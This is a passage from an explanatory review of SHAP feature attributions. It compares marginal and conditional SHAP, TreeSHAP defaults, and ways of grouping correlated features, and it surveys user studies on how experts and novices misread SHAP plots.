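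In simulations with three and ten features, they compared several ways of estimating conditional SHAP with ordinary KernelSHAP, which computes the marginal version. They measured error as the distance from the true conditional SHAP values. For a linear model with three normally distributed features, KernelSHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, its average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method. These results show how badly marginal SHAP approximates conditional SHAP, and the experiments by Janzing and colleagues show the reverse, so neither set is evidence about which version to use.

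A banking example from Aas and colleagues shows that the choice between their method and KernelSHAP matters in practice. The model predicts mortgage default from 28 features that summarise a year of account balances and transactions. The two methods agreed closely for features that were almost independent of the rest, but gave very different values for the highest current account balance, which was correlated with many other features. When Aas and colleagues added up the values within each of twelve groups of related features, the group that raised one customer's predicted risk of default most according to their method lowered it most according to KernelSHAP.

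Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal SHAP values can hide discrimination. If a model uses a person's sex, and the other features together reveal it, someone can rewrite the model to infer sex from those features. The new model treats everyone as before, but its marginal SHAP value for sex is zero because sex no longer appears in its formula.

They tested this with census data on about 49,000 Americans. They trained a neural network to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same predictions for 98.5% of people. The overall marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks.

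That zero correctly shows that the network doesn't respond to the entry for sex. It doesn't show that the network treats men and women alike, which is what most people would want to know. Conditional SHAP gives a warning here, but it can't prove discrimination, because it credits any feature correlated with something the model uses. To check for equal treatment more directly, an auditor can compare the predictions for men and women.

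If a classifier's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. Conditional SHAP values then show how much each feature reveals about the outcome.

Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use, where a random forest used ten yes-or-no answers to predict whether someone had taken LSD. They averaged the SHAP values for the probability of the correct answer, which divides the model's accuracy among the features. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The conditional SHAP values agreed with these gains. This is useful to someone studying drug use but a drawback for someone studying a particular model, since every perfect classifier of the same data would get the same explanation.

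### The difficulty of estimating conditional SHAP

Computing marginal SHAP requires only the model and some rows of data. To compute conditional SHAP, an analyst also has to estimate how the unknown features vary given the known values, for every possible set of known features.

Averaging predictions over matching cases seldom works. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. The data may include nobody else of exactly that height, in which case the average is just this person's own prediction. Allowing heights within 0.025 feet helps, but the analyst then has to decide what counts as similar, and few people are similar on many features at once.

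Aas and colleagues weighted training cases by their closeness to the explained case, which worked well when no more than about three features were known. For larger sets, they did better by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution, which can cause large errors when they don't. Frye and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to reproduce the first model's output with some features hidden. On the drug data, the second network's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the best possible 0.0436, while filling in features the marginal way gave 0.0634. They could calculate the best possible error only because the data had ten features with two values each. For most real data it is unknown, so it is hard to tell how good an estimate is.

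The uncertainty is also hard to report. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the shapr package, which offers many of these estimators, gives no confidence intervals with proven coverage for its conditional importance values. Readers of a conditional SHAP plot therefore depend on a second model, usually without knowing how well it fits.

### Which version TreeSHAP computes

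Many analysts never choose between the versions, because the software selects one by default. In the SHAP package, the version used for tree models depends on the `feature_perturbation` setting, which can be "interventional", "tree_path_dependent" or "auto". According to SHAP's current documentation, the default is "auto". With that default, an analyst who supplies background data gets marginal SHAP, and one who supplies only the model gets the path-dependent version. The documentation of an earlier SHAP release describes the same behaviour, although it lists the default as "interventional", and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) confirms that supplying a reference dataset was enough to get the marginal version.

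| Software | Condition | Version computed |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, tree explainer | Background data supplied | Marginal |
| SHAP, tree explainer | No background data | Path-dependent |
| SHAP, KernelSHAP | Always | Marginal |
| shapiq, tree explainer | Default setting | Path-dependent |
| shapr | Conditional estimator chosen | Estimated conditional |

The fourth row comes from the documentation of shapiq, another package for Shapley values. Someone who switches from one package to the other can therefore get different values for the same model without changing any setting.

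The path-dependent version follows the explained case down each tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes the branch the case would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by how many training cases went down each. These counts contain some information about correlation, so people often describe this version as conditional, but it approximates the conditional expectation poorly.

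The path-dependent version gives zero to any feature that the trees never split on. In the f = x₁ example, a tree version of the model would never split on x₂, so x₂ would get zero instead of 0.45. The values also depend on the order of the splits. Suppose two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, almost always agree, and each is "yes" half the time. A tree checks x₁ first and outputs 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. For a case with two "yes" answers, marginal and conditional SHAP both give each feature about 0.25. The path-dependent version gives about 0.5 to x₁ and almost nothing to x₂, only because x₁ comes first.

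Both research groups that favour conditional SHAP saw this weakness in their tests. In the test with ten skewed features, Aas and colleagues measured an average error of 1.181 for the TreeSHAP version of the time, almost the same as KernelSHAP's 1.182. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found that path-dependent values roughly followed the marginal ones but were larger for the most predictive feature, which trees tend to split on first. An analyst who wants conditional SHAP shouldn't assume that the path-dependent setting provides it.

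### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend a compromise, with marginal SHAP for understanding a particular model and conditional SHAP for learning about the data. They tested each recommendation in an experiment.

The first experiment used loans from LendingClub, an American lending site, and a logistic regression that predicted whether a borrower would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time from the top of each ranking. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a model like this the marginal SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when the feature moves to its average. With the conditional ranking, some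 of the ten changes were to features that the model hardly used. The experiment illustrates the difference well, but it is weaker evidence that marginal SHAP helps real applicants, who can rarely change one feature without changing others correlated with it.

In the second experiment, the task was to find genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random, and defined the response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, so it tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops a gene that affects the response and keeps a correlated one that doesn't, marginal SHAP gives the dropped gene zero credit. Conditional SHAP shares the credit within the group. When genes were ranked by their attributions,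 the top of the conditional SHAP ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the top of the marginal SHAP ranking, at every cutoff.

In the same paper, training an elastic net, a regression similar to the lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, gave much the same benefit as conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP recovered more of the true genes when applied to the elastic net than when applied to the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculation for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. A researcher interested in the data is free to change the model, so conditional SHAP may be unnecessary even in the example from the paper that most favors it.

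A third example uses survey data on 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. The linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Adding BMI to the conditional explanation gave it a noticeable share of the credit and reduced the other features' shares. This can reveal that a model relies indirectly on something its designers left out, but it also lets the analyst change the values by choosing which columns to list. If a model uses one feature and the analyst lists k perfect copies of it, conditional SHAP gives each copy 1/k of the credit.

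### Causal variants, and an objection to the compromise

Some attribution methods use knowledge of what causes what. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes become known before their effects. In the f = x₁ example with a correlation of 0.9, if x₁ causes x₂, x₁ always comes first and gets 1, and x₂ gets 0. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ comes first and gets 0.9, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.1. Causal Shapley values also use a diagram of causes, and Shapley Flow gives credit to the arrows in the diagram instead of to the features.

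Asymmetric values have this effect only with the conditional value function. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that the symmetric and asymmetric versions are the same with marginal SHAP. This is true for additive models, but when features interact, the order of the features still determines which one gets credit for the interaction.

Chen and colleagues point out in their review that the main drawback of these methods is that nobody knows the causal diagram in most applications. Sometimes part of the diagram is obvious. *RelShap* deals with tables in which one column determines another, as a postcode might determine a region. In its linear example, half of the region's marginal credit would move to the postcode, because knowing the postcode also reveals the region.

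Rozenfeld, of Capital One, uses the causal variants to argue against the compromise. Averaging the two asymmetric results above gives the conditional SHAP values, (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55 for x₁ and (0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.45 for x₂. In effect, conditional SHAP gives equal weight to x₁ causing x₂ and x₂ causing x₁, even if a third factor causes both. Rozenfeld concludes that it treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it with correlated features. Rozenfeld sees only a practical problem with marginal SHAP, which is that models extrapolate badly.

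The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if SHAP values must describe causes. Frye and colleagues take the 0.45 to mean that someone who learns x₂ can predict much of the output, which is true and involves no causal claim. Rozenfeld's argument is still a good reason not to tell a loan applicant that x₂ contributed to the decision. The problem with marginal SHAP is not always minor either, since the whole division of credit in the licence example came from extrapolation.

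### How correlation changes a summary plot

When features are correlated, an important influence can appear far down a summary plot. Suppose a hospital's model depends on illness severity and, independently, on age. Three laboratory tests, A, B and C, measure severity and always agree. All features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the mean absolute SHAP values, which determine the order of the plot's rows.

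| Model and SHAP version | Test A | Test B | Test C | Age | Top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A + 2 × age, marginal | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | Test A |
| A + B + C + 2 × age, marginal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Age |
| Either model, conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Age |

Severity affects the predictions more than age does in every row, but age ranks first in two of them because its effect is all in one column. If severity were split across many more columns, none of its tests might be among the ten features that the chart shows by default. Aas and colleagues warn that a group of features could belong in the top ten even though none of its members does.

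The two models in the table make identical predictions. Retraining can turn one into the other, such as when an analyst replaces a lasso with an elastic net. With some other methods, a new random seed may be enough. The marginal plot then changes even though no patient's prediction does, and a team comparing this year's plot with last year's could easily conclude that test A has lost its importance. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem, but it always splits the credit among identical tests, so adding a fourth would reduce each bar from 0.8 to 0.6.

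Correlated features can also make the colours misleading. In a marginal plot of f = 11x₁ − 10x₂, high values of x₁ appear far to the right and high values of x₂ far to the left. People with a high x₂ get high predictions in the data, but a reader would conclude from the plot that they get low ones.

When features are correlated, a reader can't work out a feature's conditional SHAP value from its coefficient and its own value, even for a linear model. Herren and colleagues explained the linear model −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where all the features have a mean of 0. With independent features, the SHAP values are −2, 1.5 and 0.5. With pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.75, the conditional values are −0.39, −0.03 and 0.41. The second feature has a positive coefficient and an above-average value, but its SHAP value is slightly negative because a high x₂ suggests a high x₁, which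 lowers the output and cancels the direct effect of x₂. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that conditioning on one feature changes the distribution of the others, which affects the credit that every feature gets.

### Grouping features and reporting both versions

The simplest remedy is to show correlated features as one bar. Adding the SHAP values of the three tests gives severity a bar of 2.4, above age, in every row of the table. The analyst must add the values for each patient before taking absolute values. For f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ at (1, 1), adding 11 and −10 gives the correct total of 1, while adding their absolute values gives 21.

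Some software does this for columns that encode one category. The documentation from Seldon, which makes the explanation package Alibi, describes a setting that combines such columns into one SHAP value per variable. For other features, the analyst has to decide what belongs together. Aas and colleagues did this for the 28 mortgage features in four steps:

1. They measured how strongly each pair was related with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 or −1 when two features put the cases in exactly the same or the opposite order and near 0 when they are unrelated.
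2. They defined the distance between two features as 1 − |τ|, so that strongly related features are close together whether the relation is positive or negative.
3. They merged the closest features, then the closest groups, and used a statistical rule to decide when to stop, which left twelve groups.
4. They added up each customer's SHAP values within each group.

They used the same groups for every customer, because groups that differed between customers would be hard to compare. The stopping rule has an adjustable setting, so another analyst could reasonably end up with eight groups or fifteen. A group's total also hides whether some of its features raise the prediction while others lower it, and it doesn't show which feature to change.

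Grouping features also doesn't settle the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP. The two versions can disagree about group totals too, as they did for the mortgage customer whose most harmful group became the most helpful one. Groups can still be correlated with each other, and adding up SHAP values afterwards doesn't stop marginal SHAP from running the model on impossible mixtures. An analyst can avoid mixtures within a group by treating the group as one player in the Shapley formula, so that its features become known together. This can change the group's total when features interact. If three features share an interaction worth 1, each gets one third, so two of them total two thirds. If those two are treated as one player, the interaction is split between two players and the pair gets one half.

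Another remedy is to report results from both marginal and conditional sampling, which *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends when features are strongly correlated. The paper, which separates features' individual effects from their interactions, compared the rankings from marginal sampling with those from a simple form of conditional sampling based on similar cases. Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data, but only 0.47 to 0.58 for Californian house prices. The rankings changed most for strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude.

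A comparison like this shows the analyst where correlation matters. A feature with a marginal value near zero and a large conditional one is probably correlated with another feature that the model uses. But a second chart also lets readers pick the one they like, and a difference between the charts may come from a poor estimate of the conditional values. For latitude and longitude, a single bar for location would be more useful to most readers than separate values for each coordinate in both charts, because changing a house's latitude also changes its surroundings.

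## Whether expertise reduces misreading

Choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP, or deciding which features to group, requires knowing how the method works. If people misread plots mainly because they lack training, those with this knowledge should also misread them less. Several user studies are relevant to this question, but they measure different kinds of expertise: machine-learning skill, which comes from building and testing models; knowledge of the explainer, meaning how SHAP computes its values and what it compares a case with; and domain knowledge, such as a fraud analyst's knowledge of card payments.

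Knowledge of SHAP itself should matter most for out-of-scope inferences, because the limits of a SHAP value follow from its formula. Someone can tune boosted trees for years without learning that SHAP splits an interaction equally among the features involved. But most of the studies group people by machine-learning skill or self-rated expertise, so they provide only indirect evidence about training in SHAP.

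### What data scientists think the score axis shows

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues began by watching 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Five had SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model, and six had the feature charts of a generalized additive model (GAM). Everyone also got a printed tutorial.

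The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Only one person questioned a column that listed federal employees under three different names. Ten doubted that a model built on data from 1994 would work today, but they didn't need to read a plot to see that problem. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

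A later survey of 197 people with some machine-learning experience used the same data and models. It asked them to describe what the axes of each chart represented. One axis in every chart shows a score, which for SHAP is the SHAP value.

| Description of the score axis | Local explanation | Dependence plot or GAM curve | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
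| Repeated the axis label | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| No understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The figures combine people who saw SHAP plots with people who saw GAM charts. They probably understate what people knew, since a tired participant near the end of a 44-minute survey may write only "SHAP value". Fatigue is less likely to explain the answers in the bottom row, where people often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true outcomes in the data. Anyone who makes that mistake will read a negative SHAP value as a prediction of low income.

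About half of the participants saw global and local explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident than the other participants that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less likely to call the explanations reasonable or to rate the model ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model.

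The survey also contains the best evidence that expertise helps. Participants answered four questions with known correct answers, such as which feature ranked third in importance. Those who used machine learning more in their daily work, and those who had used it for longer, scored higher. These two measures and other background factors together accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores. Participants who had longer experience and those who read the charts more accurately were also more reluctant to deploy the faulty model.

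Self-rated familiarity with interpretability and with the tool did not significantly predict the scores once the analysis accounted for machine-learning experience. This is weak evidence against the value of knowing how the explainer works, because people can feel familiar with SHAP without knowing its formula, and familiarity tends to go with experience, which makes their effects hard to separate. The four questions also tested only whether people could read off what a chart shows, which takes little knowledge of how SHAP works.

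Experience did not guarantee that participants would notice problems either. One with four years of experience looked at the rearranged charts and saw nothing wrong, while one with two months noticed the spike in age and worried about it. Kaur and colleagues did not plan their analyses of experience in advance, so the results are suggestive rather than conclusive evidence of a link.

### Quick answers from finished plots

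*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later experiment, proposes a reason why skilled people misuse these tools. It starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited time, information and mental capacity. Instead of comparing every option, they often take the first one that seems good enough, a habit the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing. This usually serves people well, but it fails when the option that looks good enough is wrong.

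In an example using data on Titanic passengers, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and someone asks which change would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare from $52.55 to $10 would reverse it, but raising the age to 70 would not, because the passenger would still be in first class. A reader who looks only at a plot for age will pick the wrong change, because older passengers were less likely to survive.

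The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then tested 119 practitioners in five groups. The practitioners had worked with machine learning for 40 months on average. The control group had a model and a coding notebook but no ready-made explanations. Two groups had static plots, one from SHAP and the other from a GAM. The last two had interactive tools. One used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard for the GAM, and the other used Google's What-If Tool with SHAP.

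Every participant answered five questions about a model that predicts income. They had to choose a feature to remove, find the ages at which a high income was most likely, work out a prediction, explain a mistake by the model, and say which change would reverse a prediction. Each question had five options, of which two were correct, two were wrong but plausible, and one was wrong and implausible. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's published counts, and the bottom row shows the results expected from random clicking.

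| Group | People | Average minutes | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Implausible and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| GAM plots | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Explanation Dashboard (GAM) | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| What-If Tool (SHAP) | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Random clicking | | | 40% | 40% | 20% |

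People with static plots spent between a fifth and a quarter of the control group's time on the questions. Those with SHAP plots scored 17 percentage points lower than the control group. Interactive tools, which were meant to make people think harder, took more effort than the static plots, but accuracy was no better. Some participants found them so burdensome that they used them only to confirm what they already believed.

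The times fit satisficing better than the answers do. People who settle for what looks right should choose plausible wrong answers more often than chance, as the GAM group did to some extent. The SHAP group's answers were distributed almost exactly as if people had clicked at random, and most of its additional errors compared with the control group were on the implausible option. Kaur and colleagues report that, among the plausible wrong answers, people mostly chose the one that looked obvious from the chart, so some readers probably did stop at their first impression. But many people in the SHAP group seem to have understood the plots too poorly to be misled by them in any consistent way.

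Some participants may also have been less skilled than they claimed. The researchers recruited through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and relied on participants' own ratings of their experience. People who overstated their skill were as likely to be in the control group as in any other, so overstatement can't easily explain the gap between the groups. But the possibility makes the low scores weaker evidence about real practitioners.

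The control group had some access to explanations. Its notebook contained code for feature importance, and one of the optional hints showed a chart of a single prediction. Its members had to look for these, and they read more documentation and wrote more code than the other groups. The experiment therefore compares finding or building an explanation with receiving a finished one. All participants got the same $25 gift card regardless of performance, and a bonus for correct answers might have led the other groups to take more time.

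The claim that experience "does not help" also needs qualifying. People with more experience of machine learning or interpretability tools showed the same overall tendency to satisfice. But those who had spent more hours with such tools, or who had a more accurate idea of what their tool could do, chose fewer of the wrong answers that a chart made look obvious. The effect of experience was small, accounting for about 9% of the variation. People who scored higher tended to be less confident and to suspect that the data contained errors.

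The GAM results suggest that misreading doesn't come only from the mathematics of SHAP. In a GAM's charts, a rising curve does mean a rising prediction, yet the GAM groups didn't do much better than the SHAP groups. In the 2020 survey, however, people with GAM charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP plots. An interpretable model seems to make charts easier to read, but it doesn't make people take the time to use them properly.

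### Novices and experts after the same tutorial

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer the strongest evidence against the idea that expertise reduces misreading. The study classed its 23 data scientists as 12 experts and 11 novices. In sessions of about 68 minutes, participants read a SHAP tutorial, explored a model of Titanic survival while thinking aloud, and answered ten multiple-choice questions. Novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, and the two groups were almost equally confident.

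Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to different ways of working. Novices studied every plot closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the plots before answering. They spent 12.1% of the session on the tutorial, compared with 8.7% for the experts. Experts typically studied one plot of each kind, skimmed similar ones and relied more on their own ideas about the data. This explanation is plausible, since the experts' habits can save time at work but lead to wrong answers on a test about details.

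However, these numbers don't support a firm conclusion. The gap is less than one question in ten, and because scores varied widely within each group, a rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from novices scoring 21 points higher to experts scoring 8 points higher.

The groups weren't very different either. All the participants were aged 21 to 30, and the experts had an average of 23 months of job experience, compared with 14 for the novices. The researchers classed people as experts if they scored at least 67% on a test of AI literacy, but adjusted the result if an interview suggested otherwise. Seven of the 11 people classed as novices had scored above 67%, one of them 94%, while one of the experts had scored 45%. The interviews may well have been a better guide than the test. Even so, the study compares people near the start of their careers with people slightly further along,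 so it provides little evidence about someone with ten years of practice.

The interviews were needed because test scores had been misleading in a first round of recruitment. In that round, 400 people did well on the literacy test, but most of those the researchers met lacked the knowledge their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round. Studies that only survey people online don't have interviews to catch this problem.

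The ten questions also favoured close reading. They covered the most important features, individual predictions, the types of plot and what their colours mean, the effects of small changes, and possible reasons for the model's mistakes. None of the question types the study describes deals with the background data, the value function or the difference between the model and the world, so a reader could get full marks without knowing what baseline a SHAP value is measured against.

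The experts' remarks suggest that they might have done better on such questions. Several wanted to know how SHAP calculates its values before relying on them. One wasn't sure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. It isn't, and a reader with that doubt is less likely to tell someone that raising the feature will lower the prediction. Novices tended to treat the plots as the truth about the data. One explained an answer by saying that the plot showed women were more likely to survive. That is true in this dataset, so the test couldn't reveal that the reasoning was unsafe.

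The experts had experience with data and a healthy suspicion of tools, but many didn't understand the explainer, and the tutorial evidently didn't fix that. Several blamed SHAP for faults that lay in the data or the model, and only two clearly separated these from faults in SHAP itself. The experts also disliked simple bar charts and preferred dependence plots, the type of chart that most easily leads readers to confuse a rising SHAP value with a rising prediction.

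### People who know the subject

Most people who receive explanations at work aren't data scientists. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) studied 410 human-resources managers in Germany. They all had some knowledge of recruitment, but their AI literacy varied. The study measured AI literacy by asking them how well they could do things such as explain how machine learning works or name its weaknesses.

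Each manager first saw a dashboard that ranked job applicants without explaining why. They then saw it again with one of three additions: a list of important features, a counterfactual ("what if?") or a summary of the ranking criteria. For each version, they judged five statements as true, false or impossible to tell. Guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average.

| Addition | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
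|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The only significant improvement, a gain of 1.37 points, was among managers with high AI literacy who saw the list of features. This suggests that expertise helps people use an attribution, but the group's low starting score of 1.98 may have inflated the gain. Managers with high literacy in the other two groups saw the same first dashboard and scored 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck call the low score astonishing and attribute it to chance. If the group had started at the level of the other two, it would have gained about 1 point, which is still sizeable but is only one result among nine comparisons.

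In all three groups, the managers who rated their AI literacy highest did worse on the first dashboard than those who rated it lowest. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. A self-rating may partly measure a person's willingness to give a definite answer, and definite answers lose points when the right answer is that nobody can tell. The additions also made managers with medium or high literacy find the dashboard more helpful and trustworthy, even when their scores fell.

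The managers saw a list of features without signs or sizes, which is far simpler than a SHAP plot. The study shows that self-rated AI literacy poorly predicts who will read a dashboard correctly, but the study didn't measure how well anyone reads SHAP values.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports on a task closer to the everyday use of SHAP. Its 37 participants made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky, using data on card fraud, credit, income and the health of pregnant women. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew a good deal about machine learning and Shapley values. They saw the model's risk score and the details of each case. For most cases, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley attributions, with short sentences describing them.

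The researchers compared explanations that filled in unknown features in eight different ways, including marginal and conditional sampling, with no explanation. None made people's decisions significantly more accurate, but several made people more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation for conditional SHAP, and 1.49 times when the background was an average case. The increase with marginal SHAP was small and could easily be due to chance.

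Once the analysis allowed for the difficulty of the cases, professional analysts had about the same odds of making a correct decision as everyone else (odds ratio 0.94, standard error 0.17), though they were typically about 12% faster. People also worked faster as they reviewed more cases, but they did not become more accurate. The model's own accuracy mattered far more than expertise or practice, and people were more likely to decide wrongly the further its score was from the truth.

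Five professionals are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and few participants knew the subject of any given dataset well. The study also measured participants' decisions rather than how well they read the charts. Someone can read a SHAP chart correctly and still make the wrong decision, because the chart shows why the model gave a high score, not whether the score is correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about misreading, but better evidence that people, including some who know the method, treat an explanation as a reason to be more confident in their decision, though it gives them no better grounds for it.

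### Practice with feedback

Practice may help more when people find out whether they were right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people with university degrees to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The AI looked for a peak or a valley in one part of each curve, and a heatmap marked the part it had used. The curves meant nothing outside the experiment, so domain knowledge couldn't help. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the right answer after each one, and then took a test of 20 more without feedback.

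| Share of the heatmap over the right part | Average accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52% |

Random answers would be right half the time. With fully correct heatmaps, the group was reliably above chance from the seventh practice curve onwards, but some people became very good at the task while others stayed near chance. With the two least accurate heatmaps, nobody got more than 75% right. Feedback can therefore teach some people to use an explanation, but only if the explanation contains the information they need. A SHAP value isn't inaccurate in the way these heatmaps were, but it can omit that information just as completely when a reader wants to know the effect of a change.

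Baer and colleagues also asked people what pattern the AI used. Of the 51 who saw fully correct heatmaps, 14 named the right one, 31 named something else and six named nothing. Some people predicted the AI's decisions well while describing the wrong rule. A study that scores only answers therefore can't show whether readers understood why their answers were correct. The experiment didn't compare people by expertise, and its heatmaps only resembled attributions, so it is better evidence about how to test understanding than about SHAP.

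### The comparison that is missing

These studies show that being a practitioner is not enough to ensure that someone reads SHAP plots correctly. People with more machine-learning experience tend to be better at reading what is on a chart and more cautious about using a model, but many still can't say what the numbers are. No study here showed that domain knowledge helps people read attributions, although none tested it fairly. The evidence is weakest on knowledge of the explainer, which is the kind of expertise that advocates of training have in mind. The studies gave everyone a tutorial or asked people how familiar they felt, and none compared readers who had learned how SHAP works with similar readers who hadn't.

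To test whether learning the theory behind SHAP reduces misreading, a researcher could recruit analysts with similar machine-learning experience and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would learn about value functions, background data and interactions, with exercises and feedback. The other would spend the same time practising with SHAP plots, without learning the theory. Because the assignment was random, talent or years on the job would be unlikely to explain a difference between the groups afterwards.

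A test of whether a course reduces misreading would have to include both questions that a plot can answer and questions that it can't, with "cannot tell" as an option for all of them. Otherwise the course could raise scores just by making people choose "cannot tell" more often. The experiment with 316 people used such questions, but most of the participants were lay people. A test for analysts should use a new model some weeks after the course and ask for their reasons. The researcher could check answers about the model by running it, and answers about cause and effect by using simulated data with known effects.

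Half of each group should also receive ICE curves for the relevant features and a statement of what the plot does and doesn't show, to help separate the three explanations of misreading. If people misread mainly because they lack training, the course should remove most errors even among those who see only the SHAP plot. If they misread because providers don't explain how to read the plot, the statement and curves should help both groups, and the course should add little. If the attributions themselves are the problem, trained readers with only the plot should become good at answering "cannot tell" but no better at advising an applicant on what to change.

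## What a model designer needs to learn

A model designer here is anyone who builds, tests or documents a model and uses explanations to do so. Designers need to know what their SHAP values measure, and when to stop studying the plot and run the model instead. A quiz about colours and axes doesn't test either of these. Designers don't need to be able to derive the Shapley formula.

### Seven abilities and questions that test them

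The studies of misreading point to seven abilities. Each question below has a definite answer, which is sometimes that nobody can tell.

| Ability | Test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the output scale and the background data | Savings have a SHAP value of −1.5 in a credit model. What does this mean? | If the scale is log-odds, savings lower the log-odds by 1.5 compared with the background cases, which the plot doesn't identify |
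| Say which value function the software used | A column that the model never uses has a long bar. Is the software faulty? | Not if it computes conditional SHAP. With marginal SHAP the bar should be zero |
| Tell a contribution from the effect of a change | Debt has a SHAP value of 0.5. How far would the output fall if the applicant repaid everything? | Cannot tell. Run the model with debt at zero |
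| Spot correlated groups | Three measures of income rank sixth, seventh and eighth. Could income matter most? | Yes. Add up the three values for each applicant, then compare the averages of the absolute totals |
| Detect interactions | Applicants aged 40 have marginal SHAP values for age from −0.2 to 0.5. Why? | The model combines age with at least one other feature |
| Say "this plot cannot tell me" | Age has the longest bar in a global bar plot. Do older applicants get higher scores? | Cannot tell. The bars have no sign |
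| Separate a fault in the data or model from one in the explainer | A dependence plot has a spike at age 38. Is SHAP wrong? | Cannot tell yet. Run the model for the same applicants at 37, 38 and 39 |

The question about −1.5 is adapted from the workbook for a University of Edinburgh course described in *Explainability in machine learning* (Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues, 2025). Another question in the workbook is whether SHAP values can be expressed as probabilities. Values in log-odds can't be converted one at a time, because the same value can mean a large or a small change in probability. A designer who wants SHAP values in percentage points has to compute them on the model's probability output.

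Researchers often confuse a feature's contribution to a prediction with the effect of changing that feature, even in published papers. Sarpong and Commey report published claims that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's SHAP value. This is wrong even for the model f = 3x. If x is two units above average, its SHAP value is 6, but raising x by one more unit adds only 3 to the prediction.

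The interaction question specifies marginal SHAP because correlation alone can make conditional SHAP values look like evidence of interactions. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap*, which presents a SHAP interface for lay users, treats a wide spread of SHAP values for one feature value as a sign of interactions. With conditional SHAP, correlation can also cause that spread. Consider again the model f = x₁, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. Among cases with x₁ = 1, the conditional SHAP value of x₁ is 0.55 if x₂ is 1 and 1 if x₂ is 0, although the model has no interactions. A designer therefore has to know which value function was used before looking for interactions.

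General skill with graphs doesn't seem to help people recognise what a plot leaves out. In a study of 200 people, Xuan and colleagues found no significant relationship between graph literacy and success on questions that were unanswerable from the explanation. On the answerable questions, people with higher graph literacy did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.20).

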